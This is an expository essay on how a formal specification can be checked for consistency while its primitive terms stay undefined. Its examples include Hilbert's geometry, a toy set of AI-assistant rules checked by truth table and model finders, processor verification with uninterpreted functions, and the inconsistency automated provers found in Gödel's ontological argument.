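# Whether a formal specification can be checked for consistency while its basic terms are undefined

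## Specifications, primitive terms and interpretations

A formal specification is a set of sentences in a formal language that state how a system must behave or what must be true of it. Software engineers write specifications for programs and communication protocols. Mathematicians do something similar when they write axioms for geometry (sentences they assume without proof), and some AI researchers have tried to specify the objectives of an AI system in the same form. Formal sentences have an exact structure, so a person or a program can work out what follows from them by applying rules. Consistency is worth checking early. A specification is consistent if no contradiction follows from its sentences. In standard logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent specification can't be used to tell which behaviour is allowed and which is forbidden.

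Every specification also contains symbols that it does not define. In geometry, "point" is one of them; in a set of rules for an AI assistant, "harm" and "person" might be. One can check the sentences for consistency before settling what those symbols refer to, because a contradiction depends on how the sentences fit together. If the sentences are consistent, the symbols could stand for something, possibly just numbers, that would make all the sentences true. But the sentences may still be false of actual persons and actual harms, and it may be impossible to build a system that satisfies them.

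### Why some terms stay undefined

If an author defines "harm" as damage to a person's interests, a careful reader also needs to know what "damage", "person" and "interest" mean. Those words can be defined too, but each definition uses other words. Because a vocabulary is finite, the chain of definitions eventually reaches a word that has no definition or returns to one it has already used. A circle of definitions does not help a reader who knows none of the words in it, so a careful author leaves a few terms undefined, called primitive terms, and uses them to define the others.

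Geometry is the standard example. Euclid's *Elements* begins by defining a point as that which has no part, but this leaves "part" undefined. In *The Foundations of Geometry* (1899; English reprint 1950), the German mathematician David Hilbert did not try to say what a point is. He asked the reader to consider "three distinct systems of things", whose members he called points, straight lines and planes, and he used words such as "between" and "congruent" for the relations among them. The axioms state how these things are related. For example, two distinct points determine a straight line, and if B lies between A and C, then B also lies between C and A.

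In a letter of December 1899 to the logician Gottlob Frege, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007), Hilbert called a theory "only a scaffolding or schema of concepts". He wrote that someone could take love, law and chimney-sweep as the basic elements, and Pythagoras' theorem would hold of them as long as all the axioms did. Klev's *Dedekind and Hilbert on the Foundations of the Deductive Sciences* (2011) defends a reading on which Richard Dedekind thought that a science begins with concepts, and that its primitive terms have a real sense, which the author conveys by elucidation, or informal explanation. Hilbert began instead with the axioms and saw no need for elucidation. His approach is enough for proving theorems, but problems arise when someone wants to apply them.

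### Interpretations and models

Formal languages have two kinds of symbol. Logical symbols keep one meaning wherever they occur: ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", ∀ means "every", ∃ means "some", and = means "is the same as". Non-logical symbols, such as "point" or "harms", have no fixed meaning. The primitive terms of a specification are the non-logical symbols it does not define using others. Logicians have no agreed general test for which symbols are logical, but the list for any particular formal language is easy to write down. Rudolf Carnap (1958) writes in *Introduction to Symbolic Logic and its Applications* that when someone states an axiom system, the logical words usually carry their ordinary meaning without comment, and only the interpretation of the other constants is "deliberately kept open". The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ are a slightly mixed case because their meaning is fixed,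 but the objects they cover depend on what is under discussion.

An interpretation supplies what is missing. It is a choice of objects to talk about, together with a choice of what each primitive term stands for among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives a homely example, the sentence "He is killing all of them". On its own it is neither true nor false. Let "he" be a certain Alfonso Arblaster and "them" the pigeons in his loft, and it becomes a claim that a visitor to the loft could verify. If the claim is true, the interpretation is a model of the sentence. A model of a whole specification is an interpretation under which every one of its axioms is true, and a specification that has at least one model is satisfiable. It is then also consistent, since a contradiction comes out false under every interpretation. (AI researchers also speak of a "world model",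 a system's description of its environment, which is a different thing.)

Carnap gave a small example with three primitive terms, P, Q and R, and two axioms: nothing that is P is Q, and everything that is R is P. It follows that nothing that is R is Q, and one can see this without knowing what the letters mean. Carnap first interpreted P, Q and R as the properties Red, Blue and Cherry, applied to the material bodies in some region of space and time. He then interpreted them over the natural numbers, as the sets {1, 3, 8}, {4, 10, 15} and {1, 8}. The axioms and the theorem are true under both interpretations. He also changed only R, to {3}, which gives another model. One number is then R instead of two, so the axioms do not settle how many things are R.

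Authors usually have one interpretation in mind from the start, called the intended interpretation, in which "person" stands for persons and "harms" for harming. Nothing in the formal sentences distinguishes it from the others. The authors know which one they intend and may have described it beside the formulas, but Carnap stated explicitly that a statement of the interpretation is not part of the axiom system.

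Axioms restrict the meaning of primitive terms without explicitly defining them. An explicit definition introduces a new term as shorthand for an expression built from older ones. Hilbert's book has many of these. It defines a segment, for instance, as a system of two points lying on a straight line, and a reader could replace "segment" with that phrase everywhere and lose nothing. The term "between" has no such replacement. Hilbert wrote that his axioms of order "define the idea expressed by the word 'between'", but they only restrict what the word can stand for, given what "point" and "line" stand for, and they leave many choices open.

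Axioms sometimes determine one symbol from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of abelian groups, which are collections of things with an addition that obeys the familiar laws. In such a group, −a has to be the element whose sum with a is 0, so plus and zero together determine minus. But zero and minus don't determine plus. In clock arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 4, for example, 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 + 3 = 1. If we swap the labels 1 and 2, and also swap 3 and 4, zero and minus stay the same, since 1 still pairs with 4 and 2 with 3, but 1 + 1 is now 3. Nineteenth-century mathematicians concluded from cases like this that the axioms partially define all the symbols together, a view that the encyclopedia calls "nonsense" and that Frege attacked. The geometer Moritz Pasch had already insisted in 1882 that geometric axioms give no meaning to "point" or "line", only relations between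 the concepts. A set of axioms does, however, define the class of all interpretations that make every axiom true.

### The assistant rules

In a toy specification, a company lays down three rules about which acts its AI assistant may perform. The rules concern two sorts of object, persons (written x) and acts (written a), and use three primitive terms. Harms(a,x) reads "act a harms person x", Requests(x,a) reads "person x requests act a", and Allowed(a) reads "act a is allowed".

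1. No act that harms a person is allowed: ∀a∀x(Harms(a,x) → ¬Allowed(a)).
2. Every act that a person requests is allowed: ∀a∀x(Requests(x,a) → Allowed(a)).
3. Some person requests some act: ∃a∃x Requests(x,a).

Interpreting these rules means choosing which things count as persons, which count as acts, and what each of the three terms stands for. The English words are there to help human readers. A program that looks for contradictions would work the same way if the terms were called K, L and M.

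Let the "persons" be the prime numbers and the "acts" the positive whole numbers. Let Requests(x,a) mean that x divides a, let Harms(a,x) mean that a times x equals x, and let Allowed(a) mean that a is greater than 1. Rule 1 is then true, because a times x equals x only when a is 1, and 1 is not greater than 1. Rule 2 is true because any number with a prime divisor is greater than 1. Rule 3 is true because 2 divides 6. The rules have a model and are therefore consistent, which we can show with school arithmetic without deciding what harm is.

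An act that harms nobody and that nobody requests can also be either allowed or disallowed without breaking a rule. Even a complete list of harms and requests would therefore not determine which acts are allowed.

### Three questions about one set of rules

Someone who asks whether the assistant rules "work" may be asking whether the rules have any model, whether they are true (or the company could make them true) under the intended interpretation, or whether they are the rules the company wanted.

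The arithmetic model answers the question about having some model, and the answer is yes. For actual persons and acts the outlook is worse. Suppose that a person requests an act, and that this act would harm somebody. By rule 2 the act is allowed. By rule 1 it is not. The rules therefore have a consequence that appears nowhere among them:

∀a∀x∀y(Requests(x,a) → ¬Harms(a,y)).

Rules 1 and 2 together imply that nobody ever requests an act that harms a person. If the terms are about numbers, this is true, because the only "harmful" number is 1 and no prime divides 1. If they are about people, it is false when even one customer asks for help poisoning a neighbour. The company can decide what Allowed covers, but not what people request or what harms them. Allowing the poisoning makes rule 1 false, and disallowing it makes rule 2 false. The rules are consistent, but when the facts fix Harms and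 Requests in this way, no choice for Allowed makes all three true.

If rule 2 is narrowed to requested acts that harm no person, the company can satisfy rules 1 and 2 whatever the facts are, by allowing exactly the acts that harm nobody. Rule 3 then holds as long as at least one person requests something. These may still not be the rules the company wanted. They allow the assistant to help a customer torment a dog, provided that this harms no person and that dogs do not count as persons. If a surgeon's incision counts as a harm, they forbid the assistant to help with the operation. Conversely, the original rule 2 may be exactly what the company wants to promise its customers, even if the facts make that promise impossible to keep.

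These questions call for different evidence. Whether the rules have some model is a matter of logic and mathematics. Whether they are true of the assistant and its users depends on what the three terms stand for and on how people behave. To find out whether they are the rules people wanted, someone has to compare them with wishes that the formulas do not contain. People easily confuse these questions, I suspect partly because the symbols are spelled like English words. A reader who learns that a formula containing "Harms" belongs to a consistent set will tend to think the result is about harm.

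### What it means to ground a term

A primitive term is grounded when something other than the axioms has fixed what it refers to in the world. Carnap's distinction between logical and descriptive interpretations partly captures this idea. An interpretation is logical if it reads every primitive term as a logical or mathematical expression, and descriptive if it reads at least one as a term for something non-logical, such as a colour. The prime-number interpretation of the assistant rules is logical, and the one that uses Red, Blue and Cherry is descriptive. Carnap thought logical interpretations were sufficient for using an axiom system within mathematics. Anyone who wants to use the system in physics or economics has to consider descriptive interpretations, as does a company that runs an assistant.

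However, a correct descriptive interpretation may not tell readers how to apply a term. "Harms stands for harming" states the intended interpretation correctly, but it helps only people who can already recognize a harm. In a passage reproduced in *An interpreted system of physics*, Carnap accepted the rule that the sign "P" designates the property of being blue, but rejected a rule that "Q" designates being electrically charged. For his purpose, the rules had to cover only elementary terms and connect them with observable properties of things. Harm seems much more like charge than like blue. Even the rules for simple terms depend on facts about people. In *Introduction to Semantics and Formalization of Logic*, Carnap pointed out that an investigator has to observe how speakers use the word "igloo" before learning that it designates a house.

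A related difficulty in AI and cognitive science is called the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a formal system's symbols could belong to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared this to learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more Chinese. He proposed building symbols from nonsymbolic representations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed the problem at symbolic AI and thought it solvable. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explicitly applies it to first-order logic, the kind of formal language in which the assistant rules are written. In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) regard the problem as still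 open and treat grounding as a matter of degree. Their framework measures a system's meanings against an intended interpretation, but that interpretation does not by itself give the system any meanings.

Harnad wanted the meaning to be intrinsic to the machine, which is more than a specification needs. The assistant rules only need something outside the axioms, such as a measurement or an agreed human practice, to tie each term to the right things, whether or not the assistant understands any of it. Requests is probably the easiest of the three terms to ground this way, since a log of messages records most of what people have asked for. The company can ground Allowed by its own decisions, for instance by keeping a list of permitted acts. To ground Harms, it would need a way to recognise a harm, ideally before the act takes place, and people who agree on every formula in the specification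 may still disagree about what counts as a harm.

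## How consistency is checked while the terms stay undefined

Two people who disagree about what counts as a harm can still check together whether the assistant rules contradict one another. They can try to derive a contradiction from the rules, or they can look for a model, meaning an interpretation of the undefined terms that makes every rule true.

### Derivations and models

Axioms are consistent if no derivation from them ends in a contradiction, meaning a sentence together with its negation. A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom, a law of logic or the result of applying a rule of proof to earlier lines. One such rule, modus ponens, derives Q from P and P → Q. Axioms are satisfiable if they have a model. One model is enough to prove satisfiability, whereas a direct proof of consistency has to cover infinitely many derivations. But each derivation is finite,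 and a model may not be. Hilbert later counted the finiteness of derivations in favour of studying them, as Dean (2020) explains in *On consistency and existence in mathematics*.

The rules of standard logic are sound, which means that under any interpretation they never lead from true sentences to a false one. Axioms that have a model, an interpretation that makes them all true, are therefore consistent. In his 1929 dissertation, the logician Kurt Gödel proved the converse, now called the completeness theorem, for first-order logic, in which the quantifiers cover objects, such as persons and acts, but not properties of objects. Any set of first-order axioms therefore either leads to a contradiction or has a model, although the theorem gives no general way to tell which. Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays later showed that if a finite set of first-order axioms is consistent, it has a model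 made of natural numbers, with relations definable in arithmetic. So a consistent first-order specification with finitely many axioms can always be read as being about numbers, whatever its intended subject. Dean notes that in a model of geometry obtained this way, the number 42 might count as lying "between" 2 and 17.

Higher-order logic adds quantifiers over properties and relations, so a sentence can begin "for every property that acts can have". Its rules are still sound, and a model still proves consistency. But the completeness theorem fails if "every property" covers every set of objects, which logicians call the full semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) describes how Leon Henkin recovered completeness by admitting general models, in which these quantifiers may cover only some of the sets. The drawback is that an axiom about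 every property becomes an axiom about only the properties that a particular model includes.

### Why one model is enough

Rules 1 and 2 of the assistant rules together imply that no one requests a harmful act. If the company adds a fourth sentence stating that someone has requested a harmful act, one can derive a contradiction.

Now suppose that someone reads Harms, Requests and Allowed as relations among numbers, or among chess pieces. The derivation is just as good as before, and the reason applies to every derivation from any axioms:

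1. To check a derivation, one compares the shapes of its lines. One has to know what "every", "not" and "if … then" mean, and to notice where the same primitive term occurs again, but not what the term stands for.
2. A derivation therefore remains correct when someone reinterprets its primitive terms, as long as each term keeps one reading throughout.
3. If a derivation from the axioms ends in a contradiction, it does so under every reading. No reading can make all the axioms true, because sound rules would then have led from truths to a falsehood.
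4. If even one reading makes all the axioms true, every line of every derivation from them is true under that reading. A contradiction is never true, so no derivation ends in one.

Because of the fourth step, a model made of prime numbers can show that rules written for people are consistent. Whether a contradiction can be derived from the rules depends only on their formulas, which are the same whether a reader has numbers or customers in mind.

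The consistency check covers only what the axioms state. Someone may believe, for example, that a person who requests an act can't be harmed by it, but if the axioms don't include this, no derivation from them can use it. To take it into account, one has to add it as an axiom and check again. Frege objected that sentences could pass such a check even though the thoughts they express conflict.

### Hilbert's points made of numbers

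Hilbert used this kind of argument in 1899 to show that his axioms for Euclidean geometry do not contradict one another. For plane geometry, Hilbert read the basic terms as follows:

- A point is a pair of numbers (x, y).
- A straight line is a ratio of three numbers (u : v : w), where u and v are not both zero.
- The point (x, y) lies on the line (u : v : w) if ux + vy + w = 0.

In school geometry, a pair of numbers gives the position of a point. In Hilbert's reading the pair is the point, and each axiom becomes a claim that one can check by algebra. Take the axiom that two distinct points determine a straight line. For the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the numbers

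u = y₁ − y₂, v = x₂ − x₁, w = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

satisfy the equation for both points. They give a proper line, because u and v could both be zero only if the two points were the same. Every other solution that gives a line is a multiple of this one and so has the same ratio. The points (0, 0) and (1, 2), for instance, determine the line (−2 : 1 : 0), better known as y = 2x. The axioms of order need a reading of "between", and Hilbert took it from the order of the numbers: along a line, B is between A and C if the x-coordinates or the y-coordinates steadily rise or steadily fall from A through B to C.

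Hilbert used only the real numbers that can be obtained from 1 by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the operation √(1 + ω²), where ω is any number already obtained. He included the square root because his axioms about congruent segments and angles require rotations, and rotating a figure involves dividing by √(a² + b²). These numbers satisfy all five of his groups of axioms. He concluded that "every contradiction resulting from our system of axioms" would also have to appear in the arithmetic of these numbers.

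This conclusion is conditional, because it shows only that geometry is consistent if the theory of real numbers is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, under Hilbert's reading any derivation of a contradiction from the geometric axioms would become a derivation of a contradiction from theorems about real numbers. Logicians call this a proof of relative consistency, and it would be worthless if the theory of real numbers were inconsistent. Hilbert knew this, and in a lecture of 1900 he called for a "direct method" of proving the axioms of arithmetic consistent, which became the second problem on his famous list.

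For geometry, later work has largely removed the condition. Dean reports that primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of step-by-step calculation with whole numbers, can prove the consistency of Hilbert's plane axioms of incidence, order, congruence and parallels, together with a modest axiom about intersecting circles.

Hilbert also used reinterpretation to show that some axioms do not follow from others. A sentence is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms remain consistent when one adds its negation. To test the parallel axiom, he kept only the part of ordinary space inside a fixed sphere and changed the meaning of "congruent" so that the other axioms stayed true. In the plane version, the lines are chords of a circle. Many chords pass through a point outside a given chord without meeting that chord inside the circle, so the parallel axiom is false. Since the other axioms are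 true, the parallel axiom can't follow from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz and others had tried to prove it by analysing what a straight line is. On Hilbert's approach, such an analysis can affect the answer only if someone writes its result into the axioms.

### One person, one act, eight assignments

The assistant rules have a much simpler model than Hilbert's, in a world with one person and one act. The three primitive terms give three atomic statements: the person requests the act, the company allows it, and it harms the person. Each can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments. With only one person and one act, "every" and "some" are equivalent, and the rules reduce to "if harmful, then not allowed", "if requested, then allowed" and "requested".

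| | Requested | Allowed | Harmful | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | false | true | true |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | true | true | true |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | true | false | true |
| 4 | yes | no | no | true | false | true |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | false | true | false |
| 6 | no | yes | no | true | true | false |
| 7 | no | no | yes | true | true | false |
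| 8 | no | no | no | true | true | false |

Only row 2, in which the person requests a harmless act and the company allows it, makes all three rules true, and this one row proves that the rules are consistent. Hilbert and Bernays called such a proof the method of exhibition, because one can point to each object in a finite model and see that the axioms hold. Hilbert's proof for geometry relied on the consistency of a theory about infinitely many numbers, but this proof does not. The table also shows that each rule is independent of the other two, because row 1 breaks only rule 1, row 3 breaks only rule 2, and row 6 breaks only rule 3.

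The number of assignments grows quickly with the number of persons and acts. With two persons and two acts there are four possible harms, four possible requests and two possible permissions. These ten atomic facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments, of which 39 are models. With five persons and five acts there are 55 atomic facts and about 36 quadrillion assignments. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than a year.

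### Programs that search for models

A satisfiability (SAT) solver can usually avoid most of this work. It takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and searches for values that make the formula true. Each time it sets a value, it works out which others follow, and it backtracks if they conflict. For one person and one act, rule 3 makes "requested" true, rule 2 then makes "allowed" true, and rule 1 makes "harmful" false. The solver reaches row 2 without trying the other seven rows.

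A model finder translates a specification with quantifiers into a problem for such a solver. It fixes the number of objects, introduces a variable for each possible atomic fact, and replaces "every" with an "and" over the objects and "some" with an "or" over them. With two persons and two acts, for example, rule 3 becomes "the first person requests the first act, or the first person requests the second act", and so on for all four combinations.

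Alloy is a language and tool for exploring software designs. Daniel Jackson writes in *Alloy* (2019) that its objects are "just atomic identifiers without any internal structure". A web server in an Alloy specification is just a name, and the tool uses only its relations to other names. The user chooses a scope, such as at most five objects of each type. A single two-place relation then has 25 possible links and so 2²⁵ possible values, and a small design with five such relations has about 10³⁷ states. Alloy adds constraints that stop the solver from checking cases that differ only in which name plays which part. A specification of this sort exposed several serious flaws in browser security.

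Searching only small cases makes sense if most design errors show up in small examples, an assumption Jackson calls the small scope hypothesis. In many case studies, people analysed a design in several scopes and found that a small one would have revealed every bug they had discovered. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but these analyses could not have found bugs that appear only beyond the largest scope tried.

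Model finders also work for higher-order logic. *Nitpick* (Blanchette and Nipkow, 2010) describes a program that searches for counterexamples to conjectures in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The program uses Kodkod, the search engine behind Alloy, to try to build a model of a conjecture's negation from "uninterpreted atoms". It tries one combination of domain sizes after another, so it finds a finite counterexample if there is one and the computer's resources last. Kodkod can also establish that there is no model of a given size. For example, it can show in less than a second that 30 pigeons do not fit into 29 holes with at most one pigeon in each. To check axioms for consistency, a user can have the program search for a model of the axioms themselves. Researchers have done this for Gödel's ontological argument, in which the central term "positive" has no definition.

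### Functions with no stated meaning

Many specifications use function symbols, such as the f in f(a), where f(a) is the result of applying f to a. If the axioms state nothing about f, it is called an uninterpreted function. Equal inputs must still give equal results, a law called congruence. Mathur, Madhusudan and Viswanathan (2019) point out in *Decidable Verification of Uninterpreted Programs* that this law holds under every interpretation of f.

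The sentences a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b) therefore can't both hold, whether f(a) is the double of a number or the mother of a person. But a ≠ b and f(a) = f(b) can both hold, as when two siblings have the same mother. A solver for uninterpreted functions groups expressions that must be equal, merges groups when congruence requires it, and then checks whether any group contains two expressions that must be unequal under the specification.

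The consequences are not always obvious. Suppose that applying f to a three times gives a, and that applying it five times does too. The first three of the five applications give a, so the remaining two must also take a back to a. The first two of the three applications therefore give a, so the third must take a to a. Hence f(a) = a. If the specification also contained f(a) ≠ a, the solver would report a contradiction, even though f is undefined.

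For formulas without quantifiers, this kind of procedure always ends with a correct answer. Mathur and colleagues prove that no procedure can verify every program with loops and uninterpreted functions, but that one exists for a class of programs they call "coherent". Roughly, a coherent program doesn't recompute a value that it has discarded, and it tests whether two values are equal before it discards anything computed from them. One of their examples searches a chain of elements for a given key, using uninterpreted functions to get the next element and to get an element's key. If the program ends by reporting success, the element it has recorded has the right key, whatever those two functions are.

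### A processor with its arithmetic left open

In *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control* (1994), Burch and Dill applied uninterpreted functions to pipelined processors, which start one instruction before finishing the previous ones. According to many designers, most bugs were in the control logic, which determines when each value moves and where it goes. Burch and Dill therefore represented the arithmetic logic unit, which adds numbers and performs similar operations, by a function symbol with no stated properties.

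The specification of such a processor describes a simpler machine that completes one instruction at each step. The two machines are hard to compare because the pipeline usually contains half-finished instructions. Burch and Dill's solution was to let the pipeline finish its work before making the comparison. From any starting state, one can reach a result in two ways:

- The pipelined machine takes in one new instruction, and then everything in the pipeline runs to completion.
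- Everything in the pipeline runs to completion first, and then the simple machine executes the new instruction.

The design is correct if both routes always leave the same contents in the parts of the processor that a programmer can see, such as the memory and the registers, which hold the values currently in use. The same function symbol represents the arithmetic unit on both routes, so if the inputs match, congruence guarantees that the outputs match, and the solver doesn't have to analyze how binary addition works.

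This made the verification fast. For a small three-stage pipeline, one run took 370 milliseconds and covered every data width, every number of registers and every set of arithmetic operations. The running time of an earlier method, which Burch had helped develop, grew roughly with the square of the data width and the cube of the number of registers. Burch and Dill then verified a five-stage pipeline for part of DLX, an architecture designed for teaching, in less than 66 seconds. When they introduced a bug into the circuitry that passes a new result directly to a later instruction, the program produced three counterexamples in about 8 seconds.

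The proof was also more general, because it held for any function the arithmetic unit might compute. For the same reason, it gave no assurance that the unit computes the right one, and Burch and Dill assumed that someone had verified this separately. Leaving a term open can also cause false alarms. Swapping the two inputs of an addition is harmless, since a + b = b + a, but a solver with no information about addition would reject a design that did so. Burch and Dill remarked that it would be useful to declare some functions commutative, which amounts to adding an axiom. Their designs were much simpler than commercial processors and left out interrupts and realistic memory systems.

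In logical terms, they showed that the sentence "the two routes give different results" has no model. A claim that holds under every reading of its terms also holds under the intended one. If it fails under some reading, it may still be true under the intended one, so the author has to find out whether the counterexample reveals a real fault or a missing axiom.

### What the checks cannot do

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure to determine whether any given first-order formula is satisfiable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none exists. Turing showed how to write, for any computer program and input, a formula that is provable exactly when the program eventually stops, so its negation is consistent exactly when the program runs forever. A general test for consistency would therefore determine which programs stop, and Turing had already proved that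 no procedure can do this for all programs.

Such a test would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can examine the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception. The conjecture is true if the program never stops, and hence if a certain first-order formula is consistent. Dean argues that Frege anticipated the difficulty in 1903. If contradictions were always easy to notice, Frege wrote, one could prove Pythagoras' theorem by supposing it false and observing that this contradicts the axioms. Some contradictions are very hard to notice. The full derivation of one that Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser found in an early system of Church's fills 162 published pages.

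Two procedures can check consistency in some cases. One program generates all derivations from the axioms one after another, and if the axioms are inconsistent, it will eventually reach a contradiction. A second program tries all finite interpretations in order of size, and it will eventually find a finite model if the axioms have one. If both run together with unlimited time and memory, they fail to give an answer only when the axioms are consistent but all their models are infinite.

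A few axioms can be consistent yet have only infinite models. Suppose a specification adds a primitive term Worse and three axioms: for every act there is a worse one, no act is worse than itself, and if b is worse than a and c is worse than b, then c is worse than a. In a world with finitely many acts, a chain of worse and worse acts would eventually return to an act already in it, and that act would be worse than itself. A model finder would therefore find no model of any finite size. The axioms are still consistent, because the natural numbers satisfy them if "worse" means "greater". Hilbert's axioms of incidence and order also have only infinite models, because they imply that there is always another point between any two.

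Some programs approximate infinite domains. Blanchette and Nipkow's program represents the natural numbers by the first few and treats the rest as unknown. It can show that a claim about every number is false by finding one small counterexample, but it generally can't show that such a claim is true.

A finite search can always determine whether the assistant rules are consistent. If they have a model, even an infinite one, then by rule 3 it contains a person who requests an act. Rules 1 and 2 are about every person and every act, so they remain true if everything except one such person and the requested act is removed. So if the rules have any model, they have one with one person and one act, and a table with no successful row would have proved them inconsistent. Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel solved the decision problem for formulas of this kind in 1928. With the extra sentence about a harmful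 request, the search has to cover two persons and one act, because the person who makes the request may not be the one it harms. None of the 32 assignments is a model, so no larger world is a model either.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits proofs of consistency in a different way. It applies to theories that include a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and derivations, so that "no derivation from these axioms ends in a contradiction" becomes a sentence of arithmetic. If the theory is consistent, that sentence can't be derived from its axioms. Any proof that such a theory is consistent must therefore assume something the theory does not prove, and one may doubt that assumption. The theorem does not prevent consistency proofs for weaker theories, such as the part of Hilbert's geometry that primitive recursive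 arithmetic can prove consistent. It also does not affect the assistant rules, which contain no arithmetic.

The theorem also provides an example of higher-order axioms that are consistent but not satisfiable. Under the full semantics, the second-order axioms for the natural numbers have only one model, apart from the choice of objects that serve as the numbers. We can enlarge this set of axioms with the sentence that a contradiction is derivable from the original ones. If the original axioms are consistent, the enlarged set is too, because otherwise the original axioms would prove their own consistency. But the added sentence is then false of the natural numbers, so the enlarged set has no model under the full semantics. A proof that a higher-order specification is consistent may therefore not establish that anything could satisfy it.

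## Value theories checked with their central term undefined

In the spring of 1970, Kurt Gödel showed the logician Dana Scott a short argument for the existence of God. It drew on Anselm and Leibniz, but Gödel wrote it in higher-order logic, with one primitive term, "positive", which applies to properties. Informally, the positive properties are the ones a perfect being should have. Gödel gave axioms for the term but no definition, so people and programs have had to check the argument without a list of the positive properties.

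### Gödel's axioms

The argument uses "necessarily" and "possibly", which logicians usually explain in terms of possible worlds. A sentence is necessarily true at a world if it is true at every world accessible from that one, and possibly true if it is true at one or more of them. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, stayed as close as they could to a 1970 manuscript found among Gödel's papers. In plain words, its axioms are:

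1. If two properties are positive, the property of having both is positive.
2. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
3. A positive property is necessarily positive.
4. Necessary existence is positive.
5. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.

One property necessarily implies another if, necessarily, everything that has the first has the second. Gödel also gave three definitions:

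- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- A property is an essence of a being if it necessarily implies every property that the being has.
- A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has that essence.

### The property that nothing has

These axioms and definitions are inconsistent because of the empty property, which nothing has in any possible world (for example, being different from oneself).

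1. The empty property necessarily implies every property. "Everything that has it is wise" can't be false, since nothing has it.
2. By Gödel's definition, the empty property is therefore an essence of every being.
3. For every positive property, there could be something that has it. If there couldn't, the property would necessarily imply everything, just as the empty property does, including its own negation. By axiom 5 the negation would be positive as well, and axiom 2 rules that out.
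4. Necessary existence is positive, by axiom 4. So at some possible world there is a being that has it.
5. At that world, there is necessarily something that has each of this being's essences. The empty property is one of them, so there is necessarily something that differs from itself, which is impossible.

The last step assumes that at least one world is accessible from the one where this being exists, because otherwise any claim that begins with "necessarily" is true there. Many modal logics guarantee this by making every world accessible from itself, but here the axioms already rule out a world with no accessible worlds. At such a world, every property would necessarily imply every other, so all properties would be positive, again contrary to axiom 2. The contradiction therefore arises even in K, the weakest standard modal logic. The derivation would still work if "positive" were replaced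 with "blue", because it doesn't depend on what the word means.

The theorem prover Leo-II found the contradiction automatically in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed it since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s, and that it took them considerable work to understand and verify the program's refutation. Benzmüller and Scott mention that the philosopher Robert Adams came close to noticing it in an introduction to Gödel's text published in 1995. He observed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, but did not state that the axioms were inconsistent. In a mailing-list exchange, *Odifreddi* (Benzmueller, 2022), Timothy Chow called the flaw "a minor, fixable bug". It is easy to fix, but expert readers missed it for some forty years, probably in part because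 Scott's version, which circulated first, does not contain it.

### Scott's extra clause

Scott's definition of an essence adds a clause requiring the being to have the property. Nothing has the empty property, so it is no longer an essence of anything, and the derivation stops at step 2. Scott added the clause because it seemed natural, unaware that it removed a contradiction. Benzmüller (2026) notes in *Proofs Without Nominals* that Gödel had included it in an earlier version of the argument. Nobody knows whether Gödel left it out in 1970 on purpose.

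One failed derivation doesn't prove consistency, since there might be another contradiction. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, therefore ran the model finder Nitpick on Scott's axioms, and it found a model. The model that Benzmüller and Scott print has one world, accessible from itself, and one being. The model contains only two properties, the universal property, which the being has, and the empty property, which it lacks. Only the universal property is positive. Axioms 1, 2, 3 and 5 are easy to verify. For axiom 4, the being's only essence under Scott's definition is the universal property, and something has that property, so the being has necessary existence. Necessary existence is therefore the universal property in this model, so it is positive.

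The 1970 definition fails in the same small world. The empty property would be a second essence of the being, and since nothing has that property, the being would lack necessary existence. Necessary existence would then be the empty property, so axiom 4 would require the empty property to be positive. Axiom 5 would then require the universal property to be positive too, which contradicts axiom 2.

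The being in Scott's model is God-like only because it has the one positive property, which everything has. Benzmüller and Scott tried a different repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence and redefines "necessarily implies" so that the empty property no longer implies anything. For this version, Nitpick found a second model, in which the empty property is positive, the universal property is not, and nothing is God-like. Benzmüller and Scott also wrote mirror-image axioms for negative properties and derived the necessary existence of an "Evil-like" being, which appears to have the same properties as the God-like being.

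With the contradiction removed, Gödel's proof still has to show that a God-like being is possible, and this does not follow from the five axioms. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, gives a model in which the axioms are true and no God-like being is possible. Its beings are the natural numbers, at a single world. Every property that all but finitely many numbers have is positive, while further choices settle the remaining properties. Being greater than ten, or than any other given number, is therefore positive. No number is greater than every number, so none has all the positive properties. Nitpick could not have found this model, because it searches finite structures and any such model must be infinite.

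Gödel closes the gap in a footnote that extends axiom 1 to "any number of summands". Any combination of positive properties is then positive, including being God-like, which combines them all. Scott took this result as an axiom. But "any number" in the formal version includes zero, and *Proofs Without Nominals* shows that allowing the empty combination makes the existence of a God-like being far too easy to derive. Benzmüller recommends allowing only combinations of at least two different properties, which is closer to what the footnote suggests.

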